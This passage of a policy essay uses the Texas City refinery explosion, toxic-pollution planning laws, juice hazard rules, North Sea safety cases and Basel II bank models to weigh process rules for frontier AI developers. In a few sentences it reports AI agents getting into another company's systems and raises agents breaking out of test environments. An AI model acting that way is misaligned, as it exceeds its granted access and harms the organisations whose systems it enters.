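| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair equipment |
| Hot work permit | Authorise welding and other work that makes sparks |
| Management of change | Review changes before making them |
| Incident investigation | Start investigating any real or potential catastrophic release within 48 hours |
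| Emergency planning and response | Prepare a plan for the whole plant |
| Compliance audits | Check compliance with the standard every three years |
| Trade secrets | Give people doing safety work the information they need, even if it is secret |

For a hazard analysis, the employer assembles a team that includes someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The employer chooses the method. In a hazard and operability study, a common choice, the team applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to the flow, pressure and level in each part of the plant. For "more level" in a tower, the team would ask what could cause it, what would happen next and what would stop it. The team must also consider where buildings stand and any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations "in a timely manner" and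 update the analysis at least every five years.

Management-of-change requirements apply when an employer alters its chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. Before the change, staff must record the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. Replacing a part with another that meets the same design specification is exempt.

The mechanical integrity rules require employers to have written maintenance procedures and to test equipment at least as often as manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, the employer must repair it before using it again, or operate it safely by other means until it is repaired. In a compliance audit, the employer checks whether its staff follow all these procedures, and must document a response to each finding. At least one auditor must know the process, and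 the auditors can all be company employees.

The elements should reinforce one another. If a hazard analysis relies on an alarm to prevent an overflow, maintenance staff should know that the alarm is critical and test it. If engineers later change the equipment, the management-of-change procedure should prompt someone to reconsider the analysis, and auditors should check whether anyone did.

The standard leaves the most important judgements to the firm. It sets no limit on how full a tower may be, how close an office may stand, or how likely an explosion may be. The employer sets the operating limits, decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and does not have to send its analysis to OSHA or wait for approval. The standard does refer to an outside benchmark, "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", but many of these practices come from engineering societies and industry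 bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute.

### The start-up on 23 March 2005

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower heated a liquid so that its lighter components rose as vapour, and the written procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. Amoco, which owned the refinery before merging with BP in 1999, had calculated from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal operation.

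The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom 9 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, but a second, independent alarm that should have sounded at 7.9 feet never did. The crew stopped when the gauge read 99% and the liquid had reached about 13 feet. Crews often overfilled the tower on purpose because too little liquid could damage the furnace.

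The operator who had filled the tower went home before the day crew arrived and left no record of which steps he had completed. Staff then misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full, and the control-room operator closed the valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. From 9:51 a.m., the pumps sent liquid into the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, while little or nothing flowed out. The tower could hold about 155,000 gallons.

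The control system displayed the flow into and out of the tower on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. The level gauge measured the buoyancy of a float, and technicians had not calibrated it for this liquid at its operating temperature. Once the liquid covered the float, the reading no longer rose with the level, and it fell as heating made the liquid less dense. To the control-room operator, the tower therefore seemed to be slowly emptying.

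| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The sight glass for checking the liquid level had been too dirty to read for several years. The day supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and BP sent no experienced replacement. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

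Just before 1 p.m. liquid finally began to leave the tower. On its way out, the hot liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the contents of the tower expanded even faster. At 1:14 the liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside. The weight of the liquid in this pipe raised the pressure at the bottom, where three relief valves opened for about six minutes and released nearly 52,000 gallons.

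The valves led to a drum with a tall stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A safer design would have sent the vapour to a flare, which burns it off. The drum's high-level alarm failed too, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of flammable vapour. The cloud exploded at 1:20, probably because it reached a diesel pickup truck left idling about 25 feet from the drum.

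All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. None of them worked on the start-up. BP had put the trailers there because the location was convenient for maintenance work on another unit. The blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away, 43,000 people had to stay indoors, and the financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

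### Where each element failed

The standard had an element for almost everything that went wrong.

| Failure | Relevant element | State of the element at Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had worked out what would happen if the tower overflowed | Process hazard analysis | On paper: teams studied the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003 and missed it |
| The tower had no upper limit for liquid, and the drum had no design calculations | Process safety information | Absent |
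| Crews routinely departed from outdated start-up instructions | Operating procedures | On paper: managers certified the instructions every year |
| The gauge, the sight glass and two alarms did not work | Mechanical integrity | Partly absent (no written test procedures) and partly ignored (supervisors knew of some faults) |
| BP put occupied trailers beside a hazardous unit | Hazard analysis and management of change | On paper for one trailer, ignored for nine |
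| Contractors stayed nearby during the start-up | Contractors | On paper: nobody applied BP's policy of moving them away |
| The start-up went ahead without a formal safety check | Pre-startup safety review | Ignored, though only BP's own policy clearly required it |
| The same stack had released flammable material before | Incident investigation | Mostly ignored |
| BP cut staff and training | Management of change | Absent from the standard itself |
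| Known problems remained for years | Compliance audits | Present, but managers did not act on many findings |

Both the hazard analysis and the maintenance failed. Reviewers assessing the safety of the relief system concluded that the tower could not credibly overflow, because it had a level gauge and an alarm. But nobody put these instruments on the list of critical equipment, and investigators found no record of work on the gauge in the previous five years. A separate review of whether the relief valves were large enough was due on 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

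Before the start-up, operators reported that the gauge and the sight glass needed repair, but supervisors decided there was no time to fix the gauge. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the alarms, also because there was no time, then initialled the form to confirm that they had finished. BP's policy also called for a technical team to check everything before a restart, but the company did not follow it. This policy was stricter than the federal standard, which requires such a check only for new or significantly modified facilities.

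BP's procedure for trailers required further analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit. The team that reviewed the first trailer correctly recorded that it was within that distance, but none of its members knew how to do the analysis. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. BP then brought in nine more trailers without any review. Being within 350 feet only triggered more analysis, so the procedure did not prohibit a trailer at 121 feet.

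The stack had remained in use for a similar reason. Amoco's engineering standard required the company to replace such stacks with alternatives such as a flare when it made major modifications, but in 1997 Amoco replaced this drum and stack with similar equipment. Managers later defended this as a "replacement in kind". Amoco's standard did not exempt such replacements, but the federal duty to manage change does. A firm can therefore replace dangerous old equipment with the same design without the review a new design would need.

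The audits worked better than most of the other elements, at least for finding problems. In 2001 auditors from other BP sites reported out-of-date procedures, as well as recommendations that had been open since 1993. In 2004 they reported that many relief valves lacked design calculations, and that the refinery had known this for about ten years. The standard requires employers to correct such deficiencies promptly, but it does not require them to send the audit reports to anyone outside the company.

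BP's own final report emphasised the staff's failure to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought this missed the underlying causes. Computer records covered 19 start-ups of the tower over five years, including the last one. The crew kept both the level and the pressure within their limits in only one of the 19. Managers had access to those records, but nobody had activated the feature meant to report such deviations to them.

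### Budget cuts and the wrong measure of safety

In 1999, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25% within three years. The manager of one BP refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Texas City's central training staff fell from 28 people to eight. An internal BP review in 2002 linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending, which had fallen by 41% during the 1990s.

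Also in 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager chose to "bank the savings". Connecting this unit would have cost more than that, so the explosion cannot be attributed simply to the choice of a smaller pipe. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase paid for breakdowns. BP's refining executives then asked for another 25% cut in 2005, and the refinery's manager persuaded them to restore less than half of it. The refinery had made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004.

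Executives believed that safety was improving because they were watching the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Before the explosion, Texas City's rate was about a third of the industry average. But most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, which a company can reduce with handrails and better habits without repairing any relief valves. OSHA's version of the rate also excludes deaths, such as the three at the refinery in 2004.

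Measures of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases, were worsening. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2003 BP stopped counting completed process safety tasks towards bonuses, and the share completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken better injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, as the trade journalist Izundu reported.

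Some people at the refinery understood the danger. On 15 March 2005, the safety department warned in its business plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Senior executives had considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

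The drum and stack had also had eight earlier serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, two of which involved fires. In six, flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level and could have exploded if it had met a spark. In the 1994 case, operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty gauge gave them wrong readings, as happened again in 2005. The companies investigated at most three of the eight. This record was enough to refute the claim that an overflow was not credible.

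BP could afford to pay for the damage, so the incentives of individual managers explain its behaviour better than Shavell's point about firms with too few assets to cover the harm they cause. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers had more reason to attend to injuries, which counted against them immediately, than to ageing equipment, which might not fail until someone else was in charge. An AI developer's executives could face the same temptation if a safeguard delayed this year's model but prevented harm only several years later.

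### Inspections before the explosion and fines after it

OSHA knew that injury rates were a poor guide to catastrophes. After the 1989 explosion, it promised to consider catastrophic risk when choosing which plants to inspect. Its plan for enforcing the 1992 standard relied on comprehensive inspections, scheduled in advance and lasting weeks or months. Inspectors would check that a firm had each required element, that the element met the standard, and that staff followed it.

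Between 1995 and March 2005, OSHA's federal inspectors made only nine planned inspections of this kind in the eight industries the agency had singled out, and none at a refinery. States that run their own safety programmes made 48, including six at refineries. Those industries had about 2,800 facilities, so at the combined pace the average plant would wait about 500 years for an inspection. An official in Houston said that his office had the only fully trained and experienced team in the country, with three or four inspectors.

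OSHA made one planned inspection of the Texas City refinery under the standard, in 1998, as part of a local programme. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints and referrals. In the 20 years before the explosion, it recorded at least ten deaths at the site and collected $77,860 in penalties.

After the explosion, OSHA found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine OSHA had issued at the time. BP also agreed to hire an outside expert to audit the whole refinery. But OSHA did not comprehensively inspect the other 29 process units, even though the refinery had two more serious accidents that summer.

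Enforcement later became much tougher. In 2007 OSHA began a national refinery inspection programme. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million in fines against BP, mostly for hazards at Texas City that the company had agreed to correct but had not. BP paid $50.6 million of those fines in 2010, promised at least $500 million of safety work at the refinery, and settled most of the remaining citations for $13 million in 2012. It also pleaded guilty to a federal environmental crime over the explosion and paid a $50 million fine.

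By 2025 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the case, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Similar accidents have continued. The Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City to a 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, where two workers died after liquid overflowed from process equipment. The management-of-change element still does not mention staffing or budgets, although the Board argued in 2007 that broader coverage would help prevent catastrophes.

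### Was the rule unenforced, or too hard to enforce?

Defenders of the standard can argue that it was sound and that OSHA failed to enforce it. It covered most of what went wrong, and inspectors could have found the same violations in 2004 that they found in 2005. Regular inspection is also practical. British regulators spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each of the country's nine refineries. Contra Costa County in California inspected 48 hazardous plants every three years with five engineers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board largely took this view and called for more inspections and better-trained inspectors.

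Critics can reply that agencies will usually have too few inspectors to enforce a rule of this kind. Judging whether a hazard analysis is good takes far longer than measuring the distance to a trailer, and an agency responsible for thousands of plants will be tempted to put it off. At Texas City, BP's auditors, consultants and safety staff had all described the danger in writing, so a lack of information was not the main problem. Another report from OSHA would have achieved little unless the agency was prepared to force repairs or shut the unit down. The hazards that remained in 2009, after a record fine and an outside audit, support this view.

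A more specific rule would have been easier to check, but it would still have needed determined officials to enforce it. In March 1992, before the new standard took effect, OSHA cited the refinery because relief valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place, and suggested a flare. Amoco replied that its design followed the American Petroleum Institute's guidance, which did not cover a tower overflowing into a drum with an open stack. OSHA withdrew the citation in 1994 and never went back to check.

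BP chose simpler rules after the explosion. It banned occupied trailers from exclusion zones and promised to eliminate open stacks for flammable material at all five refineries. An inspector can check both commitments by walking around the site.

Both readings are partly right. Frequent inspections with real penalties would probably have made the explosion less likely. But the standard could not work as intended without them, and OSHA did not provide them for more than a decade. A legislature that adopts a process rule should therefore judge it by the inspections it is willing to fund every year, including years without accidents. One disaster cannot show how such rules perform on average, because it leaves out the plants where they prevented accidents.

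### How refineries differ from frontier AI

The hazards at Texas City were physical, and engineers knew that the liquid was flammable, that towers can overflow and that start-ups are dangerous. Henry Kister, a distillation expert, had collected 900 cases of tower malfunctions, and half of the malfunctions at the base of a tower involved a high liquid level. AI developers have no comparable collection of cases, so their hazard analyses will miss things for more excusable reasons than BP's did.

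This makes Texas City weaker evidence against process rules for AI. By Coglianese and Lazer's test, a trailer or a stack suits a method rule because the technology is stable and engineers know what works. The explosion shows the danger of relying on a firm's own analysis when a fix is known. We can learn less from it about hazards that nobody knows how to fix. But BP's main failure was not acting on what it knew, and AI developers could fail in the same way however well they understood their models.

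AI also changes much faster than refinery equipment. The stack design was about 50 years old, and auditors had years to notice that the same documents were missing. An AI developer may release several models between audits held every three years, so a regulator would need to audit much more often or review each important change.

Inspecting AI companies should be easier in one respect, since only about a dozen had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. A team the size of Contra Costa's could visit each company several times a year if the state could hire people who understood the work.

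AI developers could repeat BP's mistake with the injury rate. A company can easily count how often its chatbot gives harmful answers in ordinary conversations and work steadily to reduce that number, but it would learn very little from the number about whether its agents could break out of a test environment.

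## Measured effects of process rules on pollution and food safety

Comparing many firms that a process rule covers with similar firms that it does not cover is a fairer test of such rules than examining a single disaster. Few researchers have managed this. Coglianese and Crum cite two such studies, one on toxic pollution and one on contaminated juice, in support of process rules for AI, and add that positive results are "never guaranteed".

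### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules requiring manufacturing plants to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risks from toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law is a very pure process rule, since plants must make plans but need not follow them.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to test whether state planning laws had an effect. She needed a comparison group because pollution was already falling. From 1988, the federal Toxics Release Inventory required manufacturers to report publicly how much of each listed chemical they released. By 1994 the reported total had dropped by more than 45%, with decreases in nearly every state. A state that passed a planning law in those years would probably have seen a large drop afterwards even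 if the law did nothing.

Bennear therefore looked at whether releases fell further under the planning laws than elsewhere. Suppose plants under a planning law cut their releases from 100 tons to 50, while plants in other states cut theirs from 100 to 60. The law's estimated effect is then the extra 10 tons, not the full 50.

She found that plants under the laws reduced their total releases by more than other plants. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing a process to create less waste rather than treating the waste afterwards. The second finding makes the first more believable, because it suggests how planning could have led to lower pollution.

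Plants in both groups reported to the federal inventory, so federal disclosure alone cannot explain the difference between them. But the 14 states chose to pass these laws, perhaps because their voters cared more about pollution, and their plants might have improved faster anyway. Some states also did more than require plans. Massachusetts, for example, charged firms fees for using toxic chemicals and offered them free technical advice. Bennear's result is therefore evidence about planning laws as states ran them, and the planning itself may explain only part of the difference.

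The data have weaknesses too. Plants report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. A total in pounds also counts mild and very toxic chemicals equally, so a plant that switched to a smaller quantity of a more toxic chemical would appear to have improved.

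Even so, this is much better evidence than a comparison of firms that chose to adopt a management system with firms that did not. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares such a system to a novelist's word processor, since a firm that cuts its pollution sharply may owe little of that success to the tool. This objection is weaker for a compulsory law, because the state decides which firms have to plan. Coglianese concludes from research of this kind, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, that these strategies can improve firms' performance but will not always change it much.

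### Hazard plans for fruit juice

The juice study examines a rule very similar to the federal meat rules. In 1996 contaminated juice caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. The juice's maker pleaded guilty to violating food safety laws and agreed to a record $1.5 million fine. Buzby and Crutchfield report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in April 1998 by proposing two rules, one requiring hazard plans from juice processors and the other requiring warning labels.

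The hazard rule has applied to businesses of every size since January 2004, according to NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)*. If a processor lacks a hazard plan or does not carry it out correctly, its juice is legally "adulterated", which gives processors a much stronger incentive to comply than the Massachusetts planning law does.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Like Bennear, they compared changes. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in illnesses linked to juice and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group that the rule did not affect. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

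The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general improvement in how doctors report food poisoning, but not of changes that affected only juice. Warning labels, the criminal case and the bad publicity could have made producers more careful or consumers more wary. Illness counts are also uneven because one contaminated batch can make many people ill, so a few outbreaks may have a large influence on the estimate. Regulators also tend to act after an unusually bad period, when the numbers would probably have improved somewhat without regulation.

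More important for the argument about AI, the juice rule is not purely a process rule. It also requires processors to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice by a factor of at least 100,000. Processors can choose how to achieve this reduction, but they cannot settle for a smaller one. Minor and Parrett estimated the effect of the whole rule, so their result does not show how many illnesses the planning would have prevented without this requirement.

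### Safety cases on North Sea platforms

Britain requires offshore oil and gas operators to convince a regulator that their platforms are safe before running them, which neither of these rules required of firms. This makes it the closest match to the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues propose for AI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended replacing detailed prescriptive rules with safety cases. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to show that they had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could legally run a platform without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted.

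Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by that deadline and refused none. But HSE accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvements. By March 1995 it had raised 13 problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 more that might have prevented it. The review of one floating platform led its operator to replace six mooring lines.

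HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated a 70% reduction in risk. HSE added up the deaths per year that operators expected in 13 safety cases, before and after their planned safety work. The total fell from 4 to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the decrease. These figures were the operators' own calculations rather than observed deaths, and they included work that the operators had not yet finished. HSE called the reduction potential and warned that the regulations were probably not its only cause, but Oil & Gas Journal described it as a reduction that the safety case regime had achieved.

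HSE also commissioned a survey of 21 companies. Nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. The report had recommended safety cases, so some of these companies may have been preparing for the regulations before they existed. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the disaster and the inquiry. Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

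The best study of what happened afterwards is *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. They counted leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions and are common enough to analyse. Operators reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, and HSE's system classed 192 of them as major. After allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, the study found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% in total.

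They attribute the decline to the commitment of both operators and the regulator under the safety case regime, but their data can't establish this because the data begin after the regulations took effect and include no comparison group of platforms outside the regime. When they added the price of oil to the same model, the estimated decline shrank to 0.8% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A second model, better suited to uneven counts, gave a decline of 5.1% a year with the oil price included, but this was not statistically significant either.

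The timing also fits poorly with the safety case explanation. Acheampong and colleagues' year-by-year estimates show that the leak rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then fell quickly and was 42% lower by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, but it is very imprecise and looks like an anomaly.) If writing safety cases had prevented many leaks, some improvement should have appeared in the first decade. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE ran a special inspection programme on how well operators maintained their safety-critical equipment, which fits the timing of the fall better. They had no data on inspections or on what operators spent on maintenance, so Acheampong and colleagues could not test this explanation.

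Later official evidence is mostly opinion. A UK government review of the 2015 version of the rules relied on surveys, workshops and interviews with operators, safety representatives and inspectors. Most respondents thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Respondents know the industry well, but have little experience from which to judge how it would have performed under a different system.

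Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak", even though they work in a field that develops and promotes the method. They attribute the weak evidence to a lack of controlled studies, companies' inability to share data, and the extreme rarity of the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent. Companies are also unlikely to pay for two complete safety assessments of the same system so that researchers can compare them.

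Habli and colleagues add that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, because it uses money and engineers' time that a company could have spent on other safety work. The useful comparison is therefore with the best alternative, which might be a detailed technical standard. They suggest studying the steps by which a safety case might reduce accidents. For aircraft software, researchers could check whether writing a safety case helps engineers understand better how the software might cause an accident, and then whether software-related incidents fall over five years. They say such research might find, for example, that a safety case helps only when its writers expect a rigorous review. If so, a duty to write safety cases for AI would achieve little without a regulator able to examine them.

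### Which AI harms resemble pollution

The pollution and juice studies were possible because of conditions that frontier AI only partly shares.

| Condition | Pollution and juice | AI catastrophes | AI security breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can count the harm | Yes, every year | No, none has happened | Partly, if companies detect and disclose them |
| People understand the hazard | Yes: listed chemicals and familiar microbes | Poorly | Mostly, though AI agents create new kinds |
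| Researchers can compare many firms | Yes | No, only about a dozen developers | No, but each developer may have several breaches |
| Prevention saves the firm money | Often | Often not | Often, when the developer's own systems are at risk |

Researchers can find out whether a process rule works if harms can be counted and firms can be compared. The rule is more likely to work when the hazard is understood and reducing it saves money. A plant that releases less of a chemical often has to buy less of it, so a compulsory review can reveal savings that managers had overlooked. Managers may then carry out the resulting plan even if the law doesn't require it. Some AI safety measures also benefit the developer financially, such as preventing the theft of its model, its most valuable asset. But if an assessment shows that a new model is too dangerous to release, withholding it could cost the developer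 billions of dollars in sales. Bennear's finding is weak evidence that a planning duty would be enough in that situation.

Security breaches come closest to the conditions in the studies. A developer has strong reasons to keep intruders out of its own systems, but weaker reasons to keep its agents out of another company's systems, because the other company bears much of the damage. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A process rule would probably do more to prevent breaches of the developer's own systems than breaches by its agents, unless the developer also faced penalties for the latter.

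The number of recorded breaches depends partly on how carefully developers search for them. Anthropic found three incidents in its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If a new rule made every developer search as carefully, recorded breaches could rise in its first year even as actual breaches fell. A rule that punished developers for high numbers could lower the recorded count by leading them to search less. Pollution regulators face the same problem with self-reported releases. It would help to have someone outside the company check the logs, using the same definition of a breach each year.

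The small number of developers would still make the effect of a rule hard to detect. Suppose 12 developers average five breaches a year each, and a process rule covers six of them and cuts their breaches by 30%. In one year, we would expect 21 breaches at the covered companies and 30 at the others. If breaches occur independently, an evaluator would have about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference after one year and about a 60% chance after three. Real breaches probably cluster, which would lower both figures. A law would also normally cover all the large developers at once, leaving no comparison group. A regulator could create a temporary one by introducing audits at different companies in a random order.

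Defenders of process rules can plausibly argue that fewer breaches would mean a lower risk of catastrophe, since weak monitoring and ignored alerts could contribute to both. Offshore regulators track leaks for the same reason. But managers at Texas City also had a safety metric that was improving before the explosion, and nobody has yet shown which minor AI incidents should be counted.

These studies justify trying process duties for AI harms that are common and that outsiders can verify, and a legislature could reasonably expect some improvement. They do not estimate how much the same duties would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They also do not show that planning can replace fixed limits, because the juice rule, which has the clearest measured effect on human health, included a fixed limit.

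## Gaming and paper compliance when firms design their own safety systems

A frontier AI developer under a process rule usually sets its own limit, whereas regulators set the limit that juice processors had to meet. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each company writes much of its own rule.

### Four ways a self-designed system can fail

A company can choose a weak standard, such as a danger threshold that none of its planned models will reach. It can adopt a reasonable standard but read the ambiguous parts in its own favour. It can produce the required documents without doing the work they describe, which is paper compliance. Or it can revise the standard once following it becomes expensive.

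All of these can look like something innocent, so an outsider needs evidence to tell them apart.

| Failure | Innocent explanation | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak standard | Nobody yet knew what a strong standard would be | Whether other companies facing the same uncertainty chose something stronger |
| Favourable reading | The wording really was unclear | Whether the company settles every doubt in its own favour, and how outsiders read the text before the dispute |
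| Paper compliance | The company did the work but missed the hazard | Whether the work changed anything about the product or how staff handled it |
| Convenient revision | New evidence showed that the old standard was wrong | Whether the reasons concern the danger or the cost, and whether the company already expected to breach the old standard |

A developer that honestly misjudges its models should err in both directions, so it will sometimes apply expensive safeguards to a model that didn't need them. If nearly all its mistakes save it money, honest error becomes a less likely explanation, but a single case can rarely show whether a mistake was honest.

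### Documents in place of action

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying what they had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written policies. An employer could do this and still hire and promote people much as before. This symbolic compliance doesn't require bad faith, since the people who run the office may believe in it.

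In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined about 1,000 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had therefore helped define what the law required of them. An AI regulator that judges each developer's framework by what other developers do could likewise let developers help define their own legal requirements.

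Some of these structures do work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Making particular people responsible for results led to the broadest increases in the share of women and black people in management, while diversity training did little. A process rule for AI may achieve more by requiring that someone have the authority to stop a release than by requiring another policy document.

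The best-known example of a safety case done as paperwork is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct because of a decades-old design flaw.

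The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet, and a competent safety case should have caught the problem. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose how many when it presented the work to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the project without checking it properly.

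According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. They started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and wrote the case to support it. An AI developer that has already set a release date could easily do the same. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and involving the people who operate the equipment more in writing them.

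Paper compliance can be even simpler. At Texas City, a supervisor signed off on alarm tests that he had told technicians to stop.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

The best measurements of what happens when firms assess their own risks come from banking. Banks lend mostly borrowed money, including deposits, but regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. This money is called capital, and it absorbs losses. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators want them to.

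Under the older rules, a German bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for an equally large loan to a risky one. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve each model. Banks had to have used it internally for at least three years, and they had to check it against actual defaults every year.

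Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how accurate the estimates were. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose the new approach and moved their loans over in batches as supervisors approved the models. So for several years, the estimates each of these banks reported determined its capital for some loans but had no effect on it for others.

Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks. One has moved the loan to the new system, and the other is still waiting for approval. Both are estimating the chance that the manufacturer defaults in the next year, so their estimates should be about the same. In such cases, the estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

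The averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern:

| | Loans where the estimate determined capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

An unexpectedly bad economy can't easily explain the gap, because the comparison holds for the same borrower in the same year. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. The estimates were lowest relative to actual defaults where a low estimate saved the most capital. Banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same borrower. The mismatch between capital and losses was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

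Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its risk estimate did not fall significantly. Banks underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. The paper's explanation resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Building a model involves many small choices, and a bank can favour the convenient ones without anybody deciding to falsify a number.

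The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. The banks had the expertise that advocates of delegation would expect, but their estimates of default rates were still too low. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues did not weigh this drawback against possible benefits of the reform, such as increased lending, but they see their results as supporting simpler rules with less discretion. In 2017 the international committee behind the Basel rules capped this discretion by agreeing on a floor. Banks may still use their own models, but the risk total that determines their capital cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

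Bank supervisors can check a bank's risk estimates by counting defaults. If a bank reports a 1.5% probability of default on 50,000 loans and the true figure is 2%, it should have about 1,000 defaults instead of the 750 it predicted. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, so an AI developer's estimate could be far more biased than the banks' were without anyone finding out.

### How much developers' frameworks commit them to

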